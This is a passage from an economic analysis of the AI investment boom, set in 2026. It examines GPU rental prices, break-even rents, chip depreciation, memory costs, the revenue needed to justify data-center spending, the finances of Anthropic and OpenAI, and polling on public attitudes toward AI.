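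A change in American policy may have added to supply. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*. Chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent in Southeast Asia may become available to others. But all three rents had peaked before the rule was issued, so it is unlikely to have started their fall.

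The fall also looks small beside the earlier rise. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that Ornn put the B200 at $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months before. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that, by a different measure, the B200 rose 4.7% in the last week of November while the B300 fell 5.7%. On these numbers, the autumn shortage had eased but there was not yet a glut.

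### Contract prices

The hourly indexes mostly follow spot rents, which customers pay for immediate use without a long commitment. Much of the computing power in data centers is rented on contracts lasting a year or more. A contract price is roughly the average spot rent both sides expect over the period, less a discount for guaranteed income. If the spot rent is $9 an hour and a one-year contract costs $7 an hour, customers probably expect the spot rent to be closer to $5 by the end of the year.

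In late November, contract prices were a worse sign than spot rents. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that prices on some long leases had dropped by 30–40% within a few weeks. Brokers also said that some AI start-ups were reselling rented computing power they didn't need. One seller was earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so the sellers were not all failing companies raising cash.

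These reports rest on what brokers told journalists about some leases, and no public index confirms the size of the drop. But on November 11 the same publication, The Information, had reported in *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* that start-ups that resell computing power were finding it so hard to get enough that some had begun to buy chips. The market could have turned in three weeks, or some companies may have had too much capacity while others had too little.

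Renters have good reason to expect lower prices. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, as Parekh notes. If demand grows by less than that, rents should fall.

### Resale values, delivery times and empty space

**Resale values** matter to lenders because they show what a bankrupt borrower's chips would fetch. Few reliable resale prices are public, but lenders can estimate them from rents. A used chip with three years left might rent for $3 an hour for 6,132 hours a year, with running costs of $0.60 for each of those hours. It would bring in about $14,700 a year after running costs, and three years of that income is worth about $36,600 today at a discount rate of 10%. If the rent dropped to $2, the chip would be worth about $21,300, too little to cover a $25,000 loan against it. Its value would fall by 42% when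 the rent fell by 33%, because the running costs would stay the same.

**Delivery times** usually lengthen in a shortage and shorten when orders weaken or production improves. They exaggerate both the shortage and the easing, because buyers who fear a long wait tend to order more than they need and cancel later. In November, server makers were reportedly cutting prices and delivering faster, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

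**Data-center vacancy** is the share of finished space without a tenant. The property company CBRE put it at a record low of 1.6% in the main North American markets in the first half of 2025. But tenants often sign leases before construction, and a building full of idle chips counts as occupied. Low vacancy can even contribute to a surplus of servers if buyers have nowhere to plug them in, a worry about future chip supply that 中财网 mentions.

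A shortage of data center space would hurt chipmakers such as Nvidia, which would receive fewer orders, but help chip owners, who could charge higher rents for chips already installed. Mawson (2026), in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*, cites an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity expected to open in America in 2028.

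### The break-even rent

Whether a rent is too low depends on what the chip cost and how its owner paid for it. If the owner borrows the whole cost and repays it in equal yearly payments, the sum is:

yearly payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

break-even rent = (yearly payment + yearly running costs) / hours rented

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the chip earns rent. Suppose a chip costs $37,500 installed and the owner borrows at 10% over five years. The yearly payment is about $9,890. A chip rented out 70% of the time earns rent for 6,132 hours a year, so the owner needs $1.61 an hour to cover the loan.

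Running costs might be $3,680 a year, or $0.60 for each rented hour. About $1,400 of that would pay for electricity, if the chip and its cooling draw two kilowatts all year and electricity costs eight cents a kilowatt-hour. The rest would cover space, staff and repairs.

| Interest rate | Life of the chip | Needed for the loan | Break-even rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | $1.61 | $2.21 |
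| 15% | 5 years | $1.82 | $2.42 |
| 10% | 3 years | $2.46 | $3.06 |

The chip's life affects the break-even rent far more than the interest rate does here. Losing two years of rent raises it by $0.85 an hour, while five extra percentage points of interest raise it by only $0.21. Idle time is as harmful as a short life. If customers rent the chip for only half the hours in the year, the break-even rent in the first row rises from $2.21 to about $3.10.

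New equipment now costs much more than $37,500 a chip. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in October Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. At two kilowatts a chip, a gigawatt powers 500,000 chips, so each costs about $100,000, including its share of the building and power supply. CoreWeave is a useful guide to interest rates. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) says that the company pays 7% on nearly all of its existing debt, far less than the 15% or so that its unsecured bonds yielded in October.

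| Interest rate | Life of the chip | Break-even rent at $100,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5 years | $4.58 |
| 15% | 5 years | $5.46 |
| 15% | 3 years | $7.74 |

The B200 rented for $8.92 an hour in early December, above all three break-even rents. Those break-even rents are also somewhat too high, because a building lasts longer than the chips inside it. New chips still looked profitable, even for an owner paying 15%.

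But the owner needs good rents for years, and the rent on a chip normally falls as the chip ages. An owner paying 15% roughly breaks even if the rent starts at $8.92 and drops by 30% a year. An owner paying 7% could break even with drops of about 37% a year. The B300's rent fell by 24% in just over a month, so neither owner has an especially large margin of safety.

中财网 reports that cloud companies were recovering the cost of their chips in about nine months. That is about right for the chip alone, which costs around $40,000. Including the building and power supply brings the cost to $100,000, which would take about two years to recover, excluding interest.

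Owners can avoid the risk of falling rents by signing long contracts, but these pay much less. Cape Fear Advisors compared contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months paid about $40 million, recent three-year contracts at the data center operator IREN paid over $20 million, and a group of five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

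If a data center costs $50 million a megawatt to build, repaying a five-year loan at 10% and covering running costs takes about $15 million a megawatt each year. The lowest five-year contracts pay well below that. This may be less alarming than it looks, because the lowest of them, between IREN and Microsoft, dates from November 2025, when rents were lower and equipment was probably cheaper. Still, few customers have agreed to pay today's hourly rent for five years, as a valuation based on that rent would assume.

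### The dispute over useful lives

The useful life a company assigns to its hardware also affects its reported profit. In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of choosing lives that are too long. He argued that Nvidia brings out better chips every two or three years, so spreading a chip's cost over five or six makes profits look higher than they are. Burry called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By 2028, he estimated, Oracle would overstate its profits by about 27% and Meta by about 21%.

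Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long. It pointed to the A100, a chip from 2020 that was still heavily used. CoreWeave's Michael Intrator said that when the contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company leased them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Companies can also move older chips from training new models to the easier work of answering users' questions.

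Burry answered that a chip can be in use without being worth much. An airline, for example, may keep an old plane for the holiday rush and earn very little from it. The companies also differ somewhat on how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing faster, while Meta raised the estimate for its servers to five and a half.

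Rents for older chips help check how long the chips stay useful. A company that bought an H100 for $37,500 when it came out and is spreading the cost over six years would still value it at $12,500 after four. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour and the running costs used above, the chip earns about $13,100 a year, so one more year would cover its remaining value. On this evidence, a life of six years was reasonable for the H100, and Burry's estimate of two or three was much too short.

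However, the evidence comes from a period of shortage. If the rent halved to $1.37, the same chip would earn about $9,400 in its last two years, and its owner would have to write off part of the $12,500. The companies also bought far more chips in 2025 and 2026 than in the H100's first year, mostly at higher prices. Burry could therefore be right about the newer chips even if he is wrong about the older ones.

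The dispute doesn't affect free cash flow, but it matters to investors who value shares by their earnings. Mawson reports that analysts were complaining about depreciation again by November 2026.

### Memory prices

AI servers need large amounts of DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a chip works on it, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Their prices began to climb steeply in the autumn of 2025. Samsung raised the price of one 32-gigabyte server module from $149 in September to $239 in November, according to Reuters.

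The increases in 2026 were larger. DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and were forecast to rise by about 20% in the fourth (东方财富网, *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%*, 2026). Together, these increases would triple the price in nine months. DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, 369% more than a year earlier, on shipments that were only about 4% higher (Counterpoint figures, reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*). The average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

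Data center builders are paying much of the increase in memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital expenditure rises by 50%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go to things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 would go to those other things. Purchases of other chips, buildings and power equipment could therefore shrink even as total spending grows.

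The 68% may well be too high. Alphabet currently spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking gear, so memory alone would have to take a larger share than all of that equipment does now. But even the 2026 estimate means that part of the growth in capital expenditure is just price inflation.

The same arithmetic could make a future fall in spending look worse than it is. If memory made up 68% of spending and its price halved, capital expenditure would drop by 34% even if nobody bought less equipment. That would pass the 20% threshold for the end of the investment boom. Anyone applying that threshold would first need to check how much of the fall comes from memory prices.

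Buyers of phones, computers and games consoles compete with AI companies for the same factory capacity, and memory makers earn more from servers. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reported that by October 2026 smartphone production was shrinking as stocks of cheaper memory ran out, and that costlier parts were expected to hurt laptop sales. Computer makers kept buying memory anyway because they feared an even tighter supply in 2027. *RX 7650 GRE* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reported that AMD had stopped taking new orders for one of its graphics cards, partly because of memory costs, though AMD has not confirmed this.

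Consumers' trouble is weak evidence of whether the AI boom is ending. But memory makers would have fewer other customers if AI demand fell, because some people will have put off buying a phone or laptop and others will have learned to manage with less memory.

Price rises are now slowing. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, and by no more than 5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Supply still looks tight. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading makers to cut supply by 30–50% for two or three quarters. A cut that large in total output is hard to believe, so the figure probably refers to the supply left for buyers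 without long-term agreements.

### What a glut would look like

No single price can identify a glut, but several together narrow down the possibilities:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rents for old chips fall and those for the newest hold up | Better chips |
| Spot rents fall and contract prices hold up | A temporary surplus, perhaps after a change in policy |
| Contract prices fall and spot rents hold up | Customers expect more supply later |
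| Rents fall for old and new chips, on spot and contract, and memory gets cheaper | A glut |
| Rents and memory prices both rise | A shortage, which squeezes AI developers |

Memory prices are a useful check because servers need memory, and cloud companies with too many chips should order fewer servers. If chip rental prices fell while memory prices kept rising, data center builders would probably still be expanding.

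A reasonable test would warn that capital expenditure will fall within 24 months if two conditions are both met. The 30-day average rental prices of both the B200 and the B300 must be at least 45% below their highest 30-day averages in the same index of completed deals, and DRAM contract prices must have fallen for a full quarter. Nvidia's next generation should replace the B200 in the test once it has been widely available for six months.

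The 45% limit is based on the break-even rent. A fall of that size from November's peak would bring the B200's rent down to about $5.50, at which an owner borrowing at 15% only just covers the cost of a new chip. A smaller limit would cause false alarms, because a 35% fall would leave the rent at about $6.50, slightly more than at the start of September, when rents were rising and computing power was scarce.

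In early December the B200 was about 10% below its peak, the B300 about 24%, and memory prices were still rising, so neither condition was close to being met. The pattern was closest to the third row of the table. If the reported drop in long-lease rents is typical, spot rents should also fall as the new chips arrive in 2027.

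## Measuring the pressure to make money

Expensive credit and falling chip rents would do less harm if users already paid enough to cover the cost of the data centers. Monetisation pressure is the gap between the revenue the investment requires and the revenue companies earn, together with what they do to close it, such as raising prices or selling advertising. Investors can tolerate a large gap for years if they expect it to shrink, so whether it is growing or shrinking usually matters more than its size.

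### How much revenue the investment needs

The formula for repaying the loan on a single chip also works for a whole year of investment. The five largest cloud companies are spending more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Recovering that sum over five years, with a return of 12% a year, takes:

$750 billion × 0.12 / (1 − 1.12^−5) = $208 billion a year

This money has to be left over after running costs. If half of every dollar that users pay goes on electricity, staff, marketing and other running costs, users have to pay $416 billion a year. This calculation treats AI developers and the data centers they rent as one business, so it ignores the rent between them.

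| Life of the equipment | Sales needed if 40% is left | If 50% is left | If 60% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $781 billion | $625 billion | $520 billion |
| 5 years | $520 billion | $416 billion | $347 billion |
| 6 years | $456 billion | $365 billion | $304 billion |

Anthropic's position today is probably closest to the 40% column. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent about $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion. About 48 cents of each dollar Anthropic took in therefore went to data center owners, who had to pay for electricity and staff out of it.

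Some of the things the sum leaves out would lower the requirement. Buildings last much longer than chips. If 65% of the money buys equipment that lasts five years and the rest buys buildings that last 20, the yearly requirement drops from $208 billion to about $170 billion. Companies also earn money from AI that they don't record as AI revenue, for example when Meta uses it to choose which advertisements to show.

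Counting other omitted factors would raise the $416 billion of sales needed each year. Chips that wait a year for a building or a power connection have to earn 12% more afterwards. The largest omission is the $1 trillion that the same companies plan to spend in 2027, which would need another $555 billion of sales a year. The two years of investment would then need about $971 billion a year from users, not counting anything built earlier.

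### Gartner's estimate

The research firm Gartner (2026) published the best-known estimate of this kind in October. It calculated that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the consultancy Bain had recently reached a similar conclusion.

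Gartner's $8.5 trillion figure is plausible. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 to 2030, rising to nearly $2 trillion in the last year. Recovering each year's spending over the following five years at 12% would take about $4 trillion by the end of 2030. If running costs use up half of sales, sales would need to total about $8 trillion, which is close to the $8.5 trillion.

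The revenue forecast is harder to check. Hong reports that AI software, services and consumer products will bring in $4.4 trillion "by 2030" and that at most 30% of it will count towards the investment. But 30% of that is only $1.3 trillion. The numbers would be consistent if $4.4 trillion were the revenue for 2030 alone, since the total over all the years could then be around $12 trillion.

Gartner also warned that, by the end of 2030, over $3.5 trillion of this investment could be "exposed to impairment". An impairment is a write-down of an asset that won't earn back its cost. If a company values its servers at $40 billion in its accounts but now expects them to bring in only $25 billion, it has to report a loss of $15 billion. No cash leaves the company, because it has already paid for the servers, but shareholders learn that it no longer expects to recover the $15 billion.

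This warning applies only if companies keep spending at their current pace. They could instead build less, which would reduce the write-downs but end the investment boom. Some of the "exposed" equipment might also still pay back, but late, since in Gartner's scenario the industry could reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

Gartner is especially pessimistic about neoclouds. *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner expects over 80% of them to stop operating independently by 2030, partly because it forecasts that customers will spend only $66 billion on rented AI infrastructure in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030. These figures look low. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX alone would cost about $37 billion a year at full capacity, more than half of the 2027 forecast, so Gartner has either excluded such deals or underestimated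 the market.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, so its finances are now much clearer than OpenAI's. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact quarterly figures from Anthropic's amended filing. The first-quarter figures in the first row are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

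| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion | about −12% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares and of matching their donations to charity. Shares given to staff are a real cost to existing shareholders, so the adjusted margin makes the company look more profitable than it is.

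Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than long-term capacity. If that computing power had cost a fifth less, the company would have made a profit. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, because customers' extra use added about ten times as much revenue as the lower prices took away.

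Anthropic's net losses look far worse, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but most of this is an accounting effect. Anthropic had sold notes that convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose with the value of the shares. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $72.4 billion of the first-half loss involved no cash. Free cash flow was positive, at about $3.45 billion.

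Anthropic's margin on each sale is harder to determine. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half, which would leave about 85% of revenue. Before these accounts came out, the data company PitchBook (2026) had estimated 44% for the second quarter. Research probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half, and most of this is better treated as a running cost, because a developer that stopped the research would soon be selling an outdated model.

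The greatest risk comes from Anthropic's spending commitments. The company has promised to pay about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Tully examined $630 billion of the contracts in the first filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value.

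Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, it had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, giving up some revenue for more certainty.

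Spread evenly over 20 years, the $895 billion would come to about $45 billion a year, which Anthropic could afford at its current size. If most of it fell due within seven years, it would be nearer $128 billion a year, well above current revenue. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and has since raised $81 billion by selling shares. It is therefore unlikely to run short of cash soon, even if it grows more slowly than expected.

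### What OpenAI earns and spends

OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so the best figures for 2025 come from its leaked audited statement, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly took in $5.7 billion and had an operating loss of about $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

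OpenAI's revenue then grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Its annualised revenue at the end of September was just under $50 billion, or about $12.5 billion a quarter, so it probably still lost more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue.

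In December, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target, implying a target of around $62 billion. The newspaper attributed this at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI had expected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*). The news contributed to a fall in AI shares the next day.

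OpenAI replied that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. The second claim does not cover October and November. If advertising is growing fast while total revenue stays flat, other revenue has shrunk, advertising is still too small to move the total noticeably, or the total excludes it.

Two months is a short time, and the figures come from anonymous sources. The pause may also reflect competition rather than weak demand for AI, since Google's new Neon model was gaining users in late November and Anthropic's sales jumped in the autumn. A customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic still pays for AI, but that does little to help a supplier such as Oracle, which has built data centers specifically for OpenAI.

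Forlini reports that OpenAI has about $130 billion in cash and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. Dividing the first figure by the second, as *Barron's* once did for dot-com companies, gives it almost three years at that rate. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* that internal projections put the total cash outflow from 2026 to 2030 at about $278 billion. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves $233 billion, about $100 billion more than OpenAI has now. The company was already struggling in December to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the price.

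### How revenue figures mislead

**Annualised revenue** has no standard definition. In October, investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion lower than earlier media reports had said. Blake attributes the difference to how the figure was calculated rather than to lost sales. Landymore says OpenAI adds its subscription revenue to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

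Even multiplying one month's revenue by twelve can mislead when customers pay by usage. October has one more day than September, which alone can raise annualised revenue by about 3%. The method also counts a single customer's large project as though it will recur every month. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports annualised revenue of $81 billion in Anthropic's November filing, but the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year.

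Annualised revenue is still useful because it can show changes within a quarter. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calculates that Anthropic's revenue was about $5.4 billion a month in July. The third-quarter average was about $5.7 billion a month, so most of that quarter's 47% growth must have happened by July, with little more in August and September. The $81 billion figure equals $6.75 billion a month, so growth picked up again in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026) had expected this recovery in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and attributed the summer slowdown partly to models that customers disliked.

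**Double counting** happens when somebody adds a developer's revenue to its cloud provider's. OpenAI's users paid it about $13 billion in 2025, and close to half of its $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft. Adding the two companies' AI sales together would give roughly $29 billion, but users supplied only $13 billion of that, and most of the rest came from OpenAI's investors. It is safest to count only payments by the final users.

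Sales through a partner cause a related problem, which Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* raised before the accounts came out. Suppose a business pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. If the developer counts as the seller, it reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. If the cloud company counts as the seller, the developer reports only $80 of revenue. One developer could therefore report 25% more revenue than another with an identical business.

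**Sales funded by the seller** also need subtracting from revenue, whether the funding was a loan or an investment. Revenue from AI start-ups that pay for models with venture capital should be treated with the same caution. Their payments are real, but they will stop if investors lose interest, which is when the industry will most need other revenue.

### Reading price rises, usage limits and advertising

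A company may raise prices because its customers are willing to pay more or because it is running out of cash, and its announcement sounds much the same in either case.

| Change | If the company has pricing power | If it is short of cash | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Customers value the product more than they were paying | It needs money sooner than growth will supply it | Whether existing customers renew |
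| Usage limits | More people want the product than it can serve | It loses money on heavy users | Whether users who reach the limit upgrade or leave |
| Advertising | A large audience attracts advertisers | Too few users will subscribe | Whether people use the free service as often |
| Less free service | Free users will pay when asked | It can't afford to serve them | Whether new subscriptions hold up six months later |

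Analysts can tell the difference by checking whether use and retention hold after the change. Retention, the share of existing customers who stay, must be measured for the same people over time, because new customers can hide the departure of old ones.

Suppose a developer with 10 million subscribers raises its monthly price from $20 to $25. Its revenue was $200 million a month. If 5% of subscribers leave, revenue rises to $237.5 million, and if 25% leave, it falls to $187.5 million. Revenue stays the same if 20% leave. The first month will look good either way, because people who paid for a year can't easily leave yet. It takes at least one renewal, and preferably another three months, to learn much about how many will leave.

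A price rise can pass this test and still hurt the share price. In 2011 Netflix raised the price of its combined DVD and streaming service by 60%. In the next quarter its revenue grew even though it lost about 800,000 American subscribers, or roughly 3%. But its shares fell by more than three-quarters in under five months, as investors stopped expecting rapid growth. Subscriber numbers recovered the following year.

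Usage limits are probably the most ambiguous of the four. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions, partly because some people were running its programming tool around the clock. Customers complained, but the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twelve times that of a year earlier. In hindsight, the limits reflected a shortage of computing power rather than of customers. A company that limits use is short of capacity if it is also paying high prices for extra chips, as Anthropic did in 2026, but is more likely to be short of cash if it is giving up chips.

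OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026 for Americans on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid plan. Earning $1 a month from each of 500 million free users would bring in $6 billion a year, but OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Covering all of that would take $7.50 a month from each user. Meta, which has spent nearly two decades improving its advertising, took in about $4 a month in 2024 for each person who used its apps daily.

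Developers seldom publish retention figures for consumers. Anthropic does publish net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier. The figure was about 900% in September, meaning that these customers were spending about nine times as much. This is very strong, but the measure would be slow to reveal a decline. Customers whose monthly spending rose from $1 to $10 during the year and then slipped to $9 would produce the same 900%.

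A price cut is a good sign if it comes from cheaper ways of running the model, but a bad one if the developer is only matching a rival. When a price halves, customers have to use twice as much to keep revenue level, and the developer has to pay for the extra computing. In the autumn of 2026, the prices Anthropic charged for its models fell by about half while chip rents rose.

### The case from growth rates

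Optimists can accept nearly all of these numbers and still expect the investment to pay off. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, less than a third of the $416 billion that 2026's spending requires. But a year earlier Anthropic was taking in only $1.4 billion a quarter. Growth closes the gap surprisingly fast if it continues:

| Yearly growth from $131 billion | Time to reach $416 billion | Time to reach $971 billion |
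|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 20% | 6.3 years | 11 years |

The table understates AI revenue because it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from selling their own AI products. It also understates how much equipment must earn later in its life, since equipment that earns too little in its first years has to earn more than the average afterward. Growth of 20% would clearly be too slow for chips that last five years.

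Costs have also grown more slowly than sales. Anthropic took in about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025, and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had built a very large business while using up only about $10 billion of its investors' money.

Suppliers' figures also support the optimists. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to late July, up 117% from a year earlier, according to the Software Strategies Blog. The blog also cites the bank Citi's estimate that the hyperscalers had a backlog of $1.7 trillion in contracted sales, up 151%. Ma adds that strong earnings at the chipmaker TSMC pointed to robust demand in October, and that company profits kept growing through every earlier scare.

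Nvidia's sales and the cloud companies' backlog are weaker evidence than the developers' revenue. Nvidia's sales are mostly the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, which is the investment that needs to pay off. Much of the backlog is promises from AI developers. Anthropic alone had committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies by late October, and it can keep those promises only if its own revenue keeps growing quickly. Anthropic told investors in its filing to expect slower growth over time.

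Anthropic could earn enough to pay for its data centers, with a 12% return on the hardware, and still disappoint its shareholders. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40–50% left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, and by early December its shares had risen 45%. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, Anthropic would need roughly $780 billion to $1 trillion, which means growing by about 75–90% a year for four years.

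### A limit for revenue growth

A reasonable warning sign that capital expenditure will fall within 24 months would be the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic growing by less than 10% a quarter for two quarters in a row. Combining their revenue prevents a false alarm when customers switch from one company to the other. This test should use actual quarterly revenue where possible, because annualised figures are easy to inflate.

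The limit comes from the required-revenue calculation. Growth of 10% a quarter is about 46% a year, and at that pace the two companies would take a little over five years to reach the $971 billion needed for 2026 and 2027. By then most of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives. Other companies' AI sales could shorten that time, so including them would justify a lower limit if they can be measured reliably.

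Revenue growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 may come close to the 10% limit. If Anthropic's annualised revenue stays at $81 billion and OpenAI's at $50 billion, they will take in about $32.8 billion between them that quarter, up about 11% from at most $29.5 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue will probably be higher than this. Even at 11% growth, the quarter would not count towards the warning, which would then need growth below 10% in both of the first two quarters of 2027.

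## Measuring user disillusionment

AI developers' revenue could also slow because customers lose interest. People use the word "disillusionment" for four different things: disliking AI, distrusting it, being disappointed by a product, and using or paying for it less. Only the last reduces revenue directly. A nurse may dislike AI because of the electricity it consumes, distrust its medical advice, and find the hospital's note-taking software much worse than promised. But if the nurse still uses the software on every shift and the hospital renews the contract, the developer loses no revenue.

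### Dislike and distrust

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, run by the Associated Press and the polling organisation NORC. In late September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so a change between two such polls has to be about four points before it is likely to be real.

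Public opinion of AI has been a poor guide to how many people use it. The share of American adults who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Yet the share who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 18% to 34%. Trust can also rise while concern remains high. In Gallup's polls for Bentley University, the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% to 31% over the same two years.

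A Brookings Institution commentary of November 2025 argued that trust drives adoption, which brings in the revenue needed to justify AI share prices. That may be true in the long run, but people often keep using products from companies they distrust. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's monthly users still grew by about 9% that year, and its revenue grew by 37%. Its shares fell 19% in one day in July, when the company forecast slower growth and higher costs, some for safety and security.

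Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned in November 2026 that a loss of public trust in AI could affect asset values until companies and governments dealt with the causes. According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), he also named three other dangers: investors may overestimate returns, returns may arrive late, and investors may price competing companies as though all will succeed. Bailey did not call AI a bubble, saying "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science", and he was optimistic about the technology itself.

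User disillusionment is a plausible warning sign even if people keep using AI, because those who distrust it can demand stricter laws or vote against data centers. Polls are therefore more useful for judging political risk than for forecasting sales.

### How many businesses use or pay for AI

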